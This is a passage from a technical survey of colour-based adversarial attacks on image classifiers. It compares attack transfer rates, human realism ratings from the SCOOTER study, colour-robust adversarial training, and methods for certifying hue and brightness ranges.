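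Natural Color Fool succeeds on 54.5% of the photographs, averaged over four attacked networks and all the unseen ones. The random hue and saturation attack of 2018 is second, 15 percentage points lower. All the attacks ran at their default strengths, so the comparison doesn't show which transfers best for a given change in appearance. For example, ACE's success rates are often only about ten points above the error rates on untouched photographs, but ACE alters the pictures much less.

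Removing parts of the attack shows what each contributes. These figures are for pictures made on Inception-v3.

| Version | Inception-v3 (attacked) | Average of eight unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no gradient steps | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| Ten rounds, no gradient steps | 66.1% | 38.5% |
| One round with gradient steps | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Ten rounds with gradient steps | 83.8% | 46.8% |

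The unseen networks misclassify 11% of untouched photographs on average, so most of the transfer comes from choosing the best of 50 borrowed colour schemes. The gradient steps then raise success on the unseen networks as well as on the attacked one. Evidently, an attack that follows a gradient need not overfit to one network when the gradient can adjust only nine numbers within a narrow range. Shamsabadi and colleagues had suggested that following a gradient causes such overfitting.

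*Natural Color Fool* also reports that several defences make the attack stronger, but this conclusion changes once the errors that the defences cause on untouched photographs are subtracted. In the reported results, images made on Inception-v3 fooled VGG19 more often after they were compressed or cleaned by a network trained to remove adversarial noise.

| Processing before VGG19 | Errors, untouched | Errors, attacked | Difference |
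|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% | 46.3 |
| JPEG compression | 17.4% | 62.6% | 45.2 |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 28.2% | 73.5% | 45.3 |
| NRP, a cleaning network | 16.8% | 66.2% | 49.4 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 11.2 |

Greyscale conversion removes about three quarters of the damage that the attack adds, but it causes more errors on ordinary photographs. The other kinds of processing hardly change the damage.

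### Continuing after the first wrong label

If a larger margin helps transfer, an attack should transfer better if it continues after the label has changed. Xie, He and Fang (2023) tested this in *RetouchUAA* with an attack that chains retouching operations such as changes in white balance. The attack applies them to soft regions of similar colour, and a network trained on professionally retouched photographs guides the result towards a normal style. After it first succeeds, the attack takes 30 more steps away from the decision boundary and returns the image from those steps with the best style score.

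| Measure, for pictures made on Inception-v3 | Stopping at the first success | Continuing for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success on Inception-v3 | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Success on DenseNet-121 | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Success on MobileNet-v3 | 39.9% | 43.7% |
| Success after JPEG compression | 26.8% | 41.4% |
| Automatic quality score | 64.19 | 63.99 |

The extra steps modestly improve transfer and greatly improve survival under compression, with almost no loss in the quality score. This is better evidence for the value of a margin than a comparison between different attacks, because only the stopping rule changes. The evidence is still indirect, because *RetouchUAA* reports no logits and the extra steps may also alter the images in ways the score doesn't measure.

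The same work compares older attacks after tuning them to an equal quality score. On ImageNet photographs, AdvCF and ColorFool images made on Inception-v3 fooled DenseNet-121 15.5% and 16.4% of the time, compared with 18.5% for an ordinary pixel attack. On photographs of scenes, the two colour attacks succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the pixel attack. At equal quality, colour attacks therefore do not generally transfer better than the pixel attack, at least when a program judges the quality.

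### SCOOTER's test of whether pictures look real

The evidence that Natural Color Fool's pictures look natural also came from programs. Their average technical score from NIMA, a network that rates images, was 4.94, compared with 5.03 for the originals. In their 2025 SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether attacked pictures looked natural. They tested the hue and saturation attack, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and three attacks based on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

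Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed a single object, had no visible editing and were among those the network classified correctly with the highest confidence. All six attacks were untargeted.

The study's results come from 346 people who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack, one at a time and in random order. They rated each image on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

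An attack passed if its images and the originals received practically equal ratings, meaning that an equivalence test ruled out, at the 5% level, a true difference of more than 0.2 in either direction. Fazlija and colleagues chose this margin by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. The average rating of the originals varied between these groups by up to 0.37 within one experiment, or a little under 0.2 on either side of the midpoint.

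| Attack | Success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, originals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

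Every attack failed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove a difference, because a study with too few participants would also fail, but the ratings here differ by 5 to 14 times the tolerance of 0.2. The p-values for the relevant side were also practically 1, so a test in the opposite direction would find that the originals look more real by significantly more than 0.2.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the verdict because people rated only the pictures that had fooled the network, 422 for the hue and saturation attack and 1,839 for Natural Color Fool. The hue and saturation attack may have been rated better partly because it succeeded on photographs where a mild shift was enough. Comparing the attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would remove this advantage.

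cAdv links the two human studies. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it beat every other colour attack, while SCOOTER's participants placed its pictures close to "definitely modified". The networks and settings differed, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how little a win over other altered pictures reveals about whether a picture looks real.

### The same pictures on vision transformers and beside diffusion attacks

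Fazlija and colleagues also used the successful pictures to test four networks with ordinary training. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent, where lower accuracy means more transfer.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 93.1 |
| cAdv | 74.5 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 79.2 |
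| Natural Color Fool | 65.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| DiffAttack | 52.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 61.2 |
| AdvPP | 85.5 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| ACA | 26.6 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 30.4 |

In SCOOTER's tests, Natural Color Fool lowers the accuracy of the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L by only 7 to 8 points, whereas in the 2022 tests its pictures fooled the smaller ViT-S more than half the time. The choice of photographs probably explains much of the difference. SCOOTER used photographs that were especially easy for its network to classify, and other networks probably recognise most of them by a wide margin too. SCOOTER also tested larger transformers and generated the attack images on a robustly trained network.

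The colour attacks do poorly on unseen networks when used as baselines for diffusion attacks. Of the rated pictures, 53% of those made by ACA, a diffusion attack, fooled all four networks, compared with 4% of those made by Natural Color Fool, and 61% of Natural Color Fool's fooled none. But Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to a picture whose subject has changed. This objection applies much less to colour transformations, because they leave the shapes in place.

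Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, offer a theoretical reason to expect better transfer from diffusion models. An attack that minimises a classifier's loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|$ on the pixel change $\delta$ behaves as if changes had a prior probability proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda \|\delta\|}$$

This prior favours small changes but ignores what pictures look like. The attack therefore exploits whatever features the attacked network has learned, which another network may not share. A diffusion model instead favours changes that resemble features of real images, which many networks learn. Natural Color Fool's library can be seen as a crude version of the same idea, limited to colour. Natural Color Fool transferred better than the other colour attacks, although its larger changes may explain some of the improvement.

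The transformers in these tests use designs published by 2021 and only choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models can answer questions about pictures in words, and Xue and colleagues believe they are the first to explore how attacks transfer to these models. SCOOTER includes one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only to judge how real the images look. Fazlija and colleagues never asked it to name the object, so they didn't test whether a colour attack would make it mislabel a picture.

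GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 89% of the hue-shifted pictures, 90% of cAdv's and 95% of Natural Color Fool's as modified, but only 29% of AdvPP's. It rated 96% of the originals as real. A system that screened uploads for strange colours could therefore catch most of these colour attacks, but it would presumably also flag many ordinary filtered photographs.

### Why automatic scores ranked Natural Color Fool first

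Fazlija and colleagues scored the attacks with eight automatic measures and combined the rankings by giving each attack up to five points per measure. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 points out of 40, although people had rated it lowest, and AdvPP, which people had rated highest, came fifth with 17.

Unequal numbers of pictures probably explain part of this. Most of the eight measures compare the whole set of attacked pictures with the whole set of originals. One of them, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and covariances of features that a neural network extracts. A set of 241 pictures gives a poor estimate of those covariances and covers only some of the original subjects, however good each picture looks. The distance was 147 for Natural Color Fool, which had about 2,700 successful pictures; 1,329 for the hue and saturation attack, which had about 420; and 1,865 for AdvPP,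 which had about 240. Attacks that succeeded more often therefore got lower (better) distances partly because they had more pictures.

Scores for single pictures avoid that problem but still correlated poorly with human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores that compare an attacked picture with its original. The best was TOPIQ, a neural network that estimates image quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for hue-shifted pictures, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool's and −0.06 for cAdv's. SSIM, which Chen and colleagues used in place of human tests, had a correlation of 0.07 on the hue-shifted pictures, the lowest of the 15. A slightly higher SSIM is therefore little evidence that one colour attack's pictures look better than another's.

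Within each of the three colour attacks, how real a picture looked was also almost unrelated to how many of the four ordinary networks it fooled, with rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. However, the ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale, especially for cAdv and Natural Color Fool, that their narrow range could hide a correlation.

### Whether a picture has to pass as unmodified

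Researchers disagree about whether a colour attack must leave the picture looking unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues want it to, while Zhao and colleagues and the rules of the 2018 contest allow visible changes.

The same image can pass one of these standards and fail another. SCOOTER instructed participants to count Instagram filters, greyscale and unnatural colouring as modifications. One version of AdvCF deliberately imitates an Instagram filter, so an attentive participant should mark its images as modified if the imitation succeeds. Unlike people casually looking through photographs, participants had also practised on filtered and recoloured examples, and a leaderboard rewarded them for correct answers.

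How unedited an image must look depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who recolours their own photographs so that software can't analyse them, a use that Zhao and colleagues have in mind, loses nothing if friends notice a filter, but someone who submits a photograph as evidence needs it to look unedited. SCOOTER's results weigh heavily against colour attacks for submitting photographs as evidence, but have little bearing on their use for privacy.

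Both human studies would be more useful if they had also shown people photographs with ordinary filters of similar strength, as a control. The results could then separate pictures that merely look edited from pictures that look wrong. Neither study asked people what the pictures showed, so neither tested the requirement that people keep the original label. Recoloured objects do usually remain easy to recognise.

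SCOOTER's use of a robust network also limits its verdict. The hue and saturation attack and cAdv stop once they succeed, and both probably had to change these easy photographs more to fool this network than to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures look more altered than the examples in the original papers and suggest the robust network as one reason. They argue that the finding isn't specific to this network because realness and transfer were unrelated. But that analysis reused the same pictures, so it can't show how pictures made on an ordinary network would look. The robust network is a weaker explanation for Natural Color Fool's results, because that attack's published procedure uses all its trials and the same limits whatever the network.

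Because the attacks were untargeted, the ratings also provide little evidence about pictures pushed towards a chosen label by a set number of logits. Such pictures would probably need larger colour changes and look less real. Chen and colleagues' SSIM scores fell as the required gap rose, but SSIM tracks human ratings too poorly for these scores to show at what gap people would stop accepting the picture or recognising the object.

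## Training against colour attacks and certifying a margin, 2019–2026

The usual defence against an attack is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. Researchers then attack the finished network and report the accuracy that remains, but this figure may fall when somebody finds a stronger attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no transformation within a given range, such as hue shifts of up to 20 degrees, changes the label the network gives a particular image.

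### Training on tone-curve images

Zhao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on images from AdvCF, their tone-curve attack, and another on images from a pixel attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. AdvCF used 64 pieces per curve and a parameter bound of 8, so it could change a pixel value by up to 122 grey levels, about 15 times the pixel attack's limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

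| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on the pixel attack | Trained on AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Pixel attack | 7.8 | 49.6 | 5.5 |
| AdvCF | 7.1 | 16.5 | 54.0 |

Each kind of training helps mainly against the attack it uses, and each lowers accuracy on untouched images by eight or nine points. The pixel attack seems rather weak, because it leaves the ordinary network with 7.8% accuracy, while Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel attack, under the same limit, reduced theirs to 0%. The 49.6% figure may therefore be too high.

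Training against pixel changes protected Laidlaw and Feizi's network fairly well against ReColorAdv, whose RGB version moves a pixel value by at most 0.1. This version of AdvCF can move it by 0.48, which probably explains why the same training does so little against it. Natural Color Fool, which also makes large changes, fooled a network trained against pixel changes on 92% of photographs.

The 54.0% is a fairer figure than Chen and colleagues could give for retraining against colour matrices, because Zhao and colleagues attacked the retrained network itself. But it applies to only one setting of the attack, and the network was less accurate when they loosened the parameter bound or divided the curve into more pieces. They also observed that AdvCF generally had to recolour images more strongly to fool this network than to fool the ordinary one. People are more likely to notice stronger recolouring,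 so this is a benefit of the training that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Processing the picture before classification

A defence that needs less computation leaves the network unchanged and alters each picture before the network classifies it. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression at quality 30, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood), random resizing with padding, and conversion to greyscale. They made the attack images on Inception-v3, took those that fooled another network, and measured the share that still fooled it after processing.

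AdvCF held up best overall. Compression and the median filter stopped more of the pixel attacks than of the colour attacks, while greyscale conversion stopped more of the colour attacks. Of the colour attacks, ReColorAdv survived greyscale conversion best. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because it changes brightness more than colour.

The arithmetic of the conversion shows why brightness changes survive. A common formula for the grey value is

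$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The three weights add up to 1, so raising red, green and blue by 0.1 each raises the grey value by exactly 0.1. The conversion removes a colour change completely only if

$$0.299\,\Delta R + 0.587\,\Delta G + 0.114\,\Delta B = 0$$

Most hue shifts don't meet this condition. Turning a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into a green one (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) changes its grey value from 0.38 to 0.55, or 44 grey levels. Attacks that keep Lab lightness fixed, such as cAdv and ColorFool, change the grey value much less.

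An attacker who knows that a classifier converts images to greyscale can compute gradients through the conversion and change only brightness. ALA already changes only lightness, and ReColorAdv had fooled even Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network. Greyscale conversion is therefore useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but it causes more errors on ordinary photographs.

### Several colour changes in one attack

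Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combine simple edits and train networks against the combination. Their attack can use six kinds of change:

| Change | What it does | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | shifts every pixel's hue | the whole colour wheel |
| Saturation | multiplies the saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds a constant to every RGB value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
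| Contrast | multiplies every RGB value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the picture | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pixel attack | changes pixels separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Each of the first five has a single parameter $\delta$. The attack draws a random starting value and then repeats

$$\delta \;\to\; \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true class, $\alpha$ is the step length and the clipping keeps $\delta$ within its range. It tunes one change for ten steps, applies it, and goes on to the next. During tests it stops as soon as the label is wrong, so the results contain no information about how far the wrong class leads.

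The order of the changes matters because each one clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.9, raising the brightness by 0.2 turns both into 1. Multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.7 for both, so the edge between them is lost. In the reverse order, the pixels become 0.56 and 0.63, then 0.76 and 0.83, so the edge remains.

Six changes allow 720 orders. Instead of trying them all, the attack learns an order in up to five rounds:

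1. It keeps a square table of weights, with a row for each position in the order and a column for each change. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
2. It builds a blended image. At each position, it applies all the changes separately to the current image and averages the results by the weights in that row.
3. It computes how the classifier's loss on the blended image depends on the weights, and raises the weights that increase the loss.
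4. It rescales the rows and columns until they add up to 1 again.
5. It reads off the order that the largest weights favour and uses it for the next attack.

Compared with random orders, learned ones raised the success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

### Accuracy after composite training

For their defence, Hsiung and colleagues took networks already trained against pixel changes and trained them further on composite attacks. Training from scratch proved unstable. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Where an attack combines several changes, their order is learned.

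| Training | Untouched | Hue alone | Brightness alone | Hue, saturation and pixels | All but the pixel attack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 30.8 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| Composite, learned order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

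Composite training is clearly the best of these defences against combined changes, but it does not improve accuracy against single ones. The ordinary network is as accurate as the networks with composite training under the hue attack and 12 points more accurate under the brightness attack, because it starts from a much higher accuracy on untouched images. Pixel training lowers accuracy under colour changes and rotation from 44.2% to 21.3%.

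On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one after another. The advantage of composite training grew as they added colour changes and rotation, but shrank when they added the pixel attack:

| Changes in the attack | Ordinary training | Pixel changes | Composite, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
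| Hue, saturation, rotation and brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| The same and contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| All six | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

On CIFAR-10, training with random colours gives much of the benefit of training with tuned ones. Hsiung and colleagues started with a pixel-trained WideResNet-34 that had 8.1% accuracy under the five changes other than the pixel attack. Continuing its pixel training on images with randomly drawn colour changes and rotations raised the accuracy to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for composite training on attacked images. In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran had also found random colours useful.

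Hsiung and colleagues also argue that leaderboards based on pixel attacks give a biased picture of robustness. For the top ten CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard, the ranking under a standard pixel attack correlated only 0.36 to 0.38 with the ranking under their own attack. But with ten networks, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The rankings from random and learned orders of their own attack correlated even less, at 0.16. The accuracies in the tables are stronger evidence for their claim.

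### How thorough the hue search is

These accuracies probably overstate the networks' resistance to colour attacks. The hue attack takes ten steps, each 45 degrees by Hsiung and colleagues' formula. From a given starting hue, it can therefore reach only about eight hues, and it may alternate between two of them. Hsiung and colleagues report that continuing the attack after its first success lowers the overall success rate by about 2%, so later steps sometimes undo a success.

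Older results are consistent with this. On ImageNet, the hue attack changed the label on 34.3% of the photographs that the ordinary ResNet-50 had classified correctly. An earlier random search over hue and saturation, with up to 1,000 trials, succeeded on 88.9% against a network of the same design. That search was also allowed to shift saturation much further, which explains part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack succeeded on 14.4% of images, about as often as a single random hue did against VGG16 in 2018.

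Hue is a single number, so a more thorough test could try every whole degree with only 360 runs of the network per picture. If the network with composite training kept an accuracy near 80% on CIFAR-10 under that test, the claim that it resists hue shifts would be well founded.

The hue attack's success also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it changed only 2.4% of an ordinary network's correct labels. House numbers come in many colours, so hue is little help in recognising the digits.

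### Certifying a range of hue or brightness

Even 360 trials leave gaps, because a label could in principle change between 30 and 31 degrees. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, make this argument for proof instead of search. Their method, Semantify-NN, looks for the largest $\delta$ for which

$$\min_{|\epsilon| \le \delta}\; \Big( Z_c\big(g(x, \epsilon)\big) - \max_{j \neq c} Z_j\big(g(x, \epsilon)\big) \Big) > 0$$

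Here $g(x, \epsilon)$ is the picture after a colour change of strength $\epsilon$, and $c$ is the label the classifier gives the untouched picture. If that label is correct, the expression in brackets is the true-class margin, and the condition requires it to stay positive over the whole range. If the label is wrong, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier keeps giving the same wrong label.

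Programs that certify a margin against pixel changes already existed. They pass upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the margin. To use them for colour changes, Mohapatra and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network that takes the strength $\epsilon$ as input and outputs the recoloured picture. The programs then work on a network with one input instead of thousands.

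The extra layer has to consist of operations that the prover can handle. Hue, saturation and lightness turn out to be simple in this respect. With hue on a scale from 0 to 6 and $\sigma_i(h) = \max(h - i, 0)$, the amount of red at hue $h$ is

$$\phi_R(h) = 1 + \sigma_2(h) + \sigma_4(h) - \sigma_1(h) - \sigma_5(h)$$

The function for the red channel stays at 1 from red to yellow, falls to 0 by green, stays at 0 until blue and then rises again. The green and blue channels have similar formulas. If ε is the hue shift in units of 60 degrees, a shift between 0 and 1 turns the red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.8, 0.2 + 0.6ε, 0.2). A shift of 30 degrees (ε = 0.5) gives the orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2).

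That shift raises the green value by 0.3. Without the extra layer, a prover would have to allow every value in the picture to change by 0.3 independently. That set includes pictures with most of their contrast removed, so no useful proof over it is possible. This is why Semantify-NN, according to Mohapatra and colleagues, certifies ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than a direct translation into pixel norms does.

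The bounds are still loose because each $\max$ in the network has a kink, which the prover encloses between straight lines. The lines fit more tightly when the range of inputs is narrower, and they fit exactly when the range doesn't include the kink. Splitting the range of $\epsilon$ into parts therefore tightens the bounds, and Mohapatra and colleagues report that their splitting technique enlarges the certificates by a further 100% to 300%. A negative lower bound on the margin doesn't prove that some hue fools the network, because the bound may be too loose.

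A certificate in degrees of hue has a unit, unlike a lead in logits, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Mohapatra and colleagues emphasise improvement factors, which have no unit, and a range that has grown a thousandfold may still be small.

Their certificates cover hue, saturation and lightness one at a time, and brightness and contrast together. They tested small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. The certificates don't cover cAdv or Natural Color Fool, whose methods for choosing colours are far more complicated.

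Tone curves and colour matrices would be easier to include. For a fixed picture, each new pixel value under ACE's curve is a weighted sum of the curve's parameters, so a single linear layer could represent the filter exactly. The same holds for Chen and colleagues' matrices before clipping. But with 192 parameters instead of one or two, the bounds would be much looser and splitting the range would soon become impractical.

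### Smoothing over random colour changes

Transformation-specific smoothing, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, certifies a modified classifier instead of the original network. The modified classifier applies many random versions of the colour change to a picture, runs the network on each and returns the most frequent label. The certificate depends only on these votes, so the method works with a network of any size or design.

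Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose the classifier adds a random constant to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network returns the leading label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. If an attacker first shifts the brightness by $\delta$, the two shifts add up, and the total follows the same distribution with its mean moved to $\delta$. However the network behaves, the probability of the leading label can then fall no lower than

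$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - |\delta|/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up's can rise no higher than the same expression with $p_B$ and a plus sign. The leading label keeps its lead as long as

$$|\delta| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the safe radius is $0.1 \times 2.56 = 0.256$. A shift of 0.1 leaves the leading label with at least 78% of the votes, and at 0.256 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, a tie.

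| Probability of leading label | Probability of runner-up | Safe radius for σ = 0.2 | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.051 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.256 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.465 | 119 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.618 | 158 |

These are shares of votes, not softmax probabilities. A network can give a picture's label a softmax probability of 99.9% and still mislabel a third of the picture's brightened copies. Like a softmax margin, the vote margin can't exceed 1, but the inverse function stretches the top of the scale, so the step from 0.99 to 0.999 still adds 39 grey levels.

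In practice the classifier must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of votes. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% sure only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.49. With 10,000 copies the limit is 0.64.

The derivation requires two successive changes to equal one larger change. Unclipped brightness shifts meet this condition, but pixel values in an attacker's picture are limited to between 0 and 1. If a shift of 0.1 pushes a pixel from 0.95 to 1, the later random shift can't restore the lost 0.05, and the certificate no longer strictly applies. Contrast factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The radius of 0.256 in the logarithm covers factors from 0.77 to 1.29, nearly the range that Hsiung and colleagues allow.

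Hue shifts add up exactly because hue is circular. On a scale where the whole wheel is 1, a radius of 0.256 is 92 degrees. If the random hue shift is drawn evenly from the entire wheel, the random copies of a shifted picture have the same distribution as those of the original, so the exact vote is the same for every hue shift, whatever the network. This removes the hue part of the 2018 attack. However, the classifier can no longer use absolute hue, and a network that wasn't trained on randomly coloured images would probably lose much of its accuracy.

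### An adjusted margin from research on text

In June 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* proposed a margin that takes the attack into account from the start. The paper studies attacks on text, in which the attacker rewords a sentence to change a financial classifier's output from, say, "positive" to "neutral", while keeping the sentence's meaning almost the same as measured by a second language model, the proxy. The experiments use only sentences from financial news.

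The mathematics is more general. Let $m$ be the ordinary margin and $u$ a list of small changes that the attacker can combine. Let $g$ list how fast the margin responds to each change. A matrix $B$ describes how far the changes move the input in the proxy's judgement, so that $u$ costs $\sqrt{u^\top B u}$. For an attacker with a budget of $\eta$, the adjusted margin is

$$m_\eta = m - \eta \sqrt{g^\top B^{-1} g}$$

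The second term is the largest loss of margin that changes within the budget can cause, assuming the margin responds linearly to them. If $m_\eta$ is positive, the label is correct and, under this approximation, no change within the budget can alter it.

For a colour attack, $u$ could consist of a brightness shift and a hue shift, with its size measured by the visible colour difference. Suppose the margin is 2 logits and changes by 3 logits per unit of brightness and 4 per unit of hue. Suppose also that a unit of hue is twice as visible as a unit of brightness, so $B$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. Then $g^\top B^{-1} g = 9/1 + 16/4 = 13$, and an attack with a budget of 0.4 can reduce the margin by up to $0.4 \times 3.61 = 1.44$ logits, which gives an adjusted margin of 0.56.

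Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also use the name "attackability-adjusted margin" for a ratio,

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{g^\top B^{-1} g}}$$

which is 2/3.61 = 0.55 in the example. It is the smallest budget at which the label can change, again in the straight-line approximation. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes the subtracted version 100 times larger and leaves the ratio as it was, so only the ratio is suitable for comparing networks. It resembles dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant, except that it uses the slope at one picture and in the directions open to the attacker.

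The theory assumes that the classifier's internal representation and the proxy's output both respond smoothly to the changes, and that the classifier computes its scores from that representation by a linear formula, as the last layer of most networks does. Every change must also affect the proxy's output, because otherwise an attacker could make unlimited use of a change that affects the classifier but not the proxy. A further theorem limits the share of new examples with a negative adjusted margin, using the share of sample examples whose adjusted margin falls below a small positive threshold. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source.

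Colour suits some of these assumptions better than text does. A hue shift is a continuous number, whereas Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have to invent a continuous stand-in for rewording. In a completely grey picture, a hue shift has a measured size of zero, but it also has no effect, so one can leave it out. Clipping and the corners of the hue formula break the smoothness assumption at some pixels. With 1,000 classes, one would also have to subtract a separate penalty for each rival class, because a class that trails by 3 logits may catch up sooner than one that trails by 2 if its score responds more strongly to colour.

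The linear approximation is the main obstacle. In the experiments on text, it closely matched the change in the score up to a budget of about 0.03, but the attack's rewordings all lay beyond about 0.25. The ratio was still useful for ranking sentences. Across 184 sentences, its rank correlation with the smallest budget at which a rewording changed the label was 0.58, although the ratio underestimated that budget every time.

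Colour attacks probably also go beyond the range where the margin changes in a straight line, since each further logit tended to require more colour change in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An adjusted margin for colour might therefore identify the photographs whose labels change most easily, and this would be worth testing against a search over all hues. It could certify a hue range, as Semantify-NN does, only with a proven limit on how far the margin can depart from the straight line.
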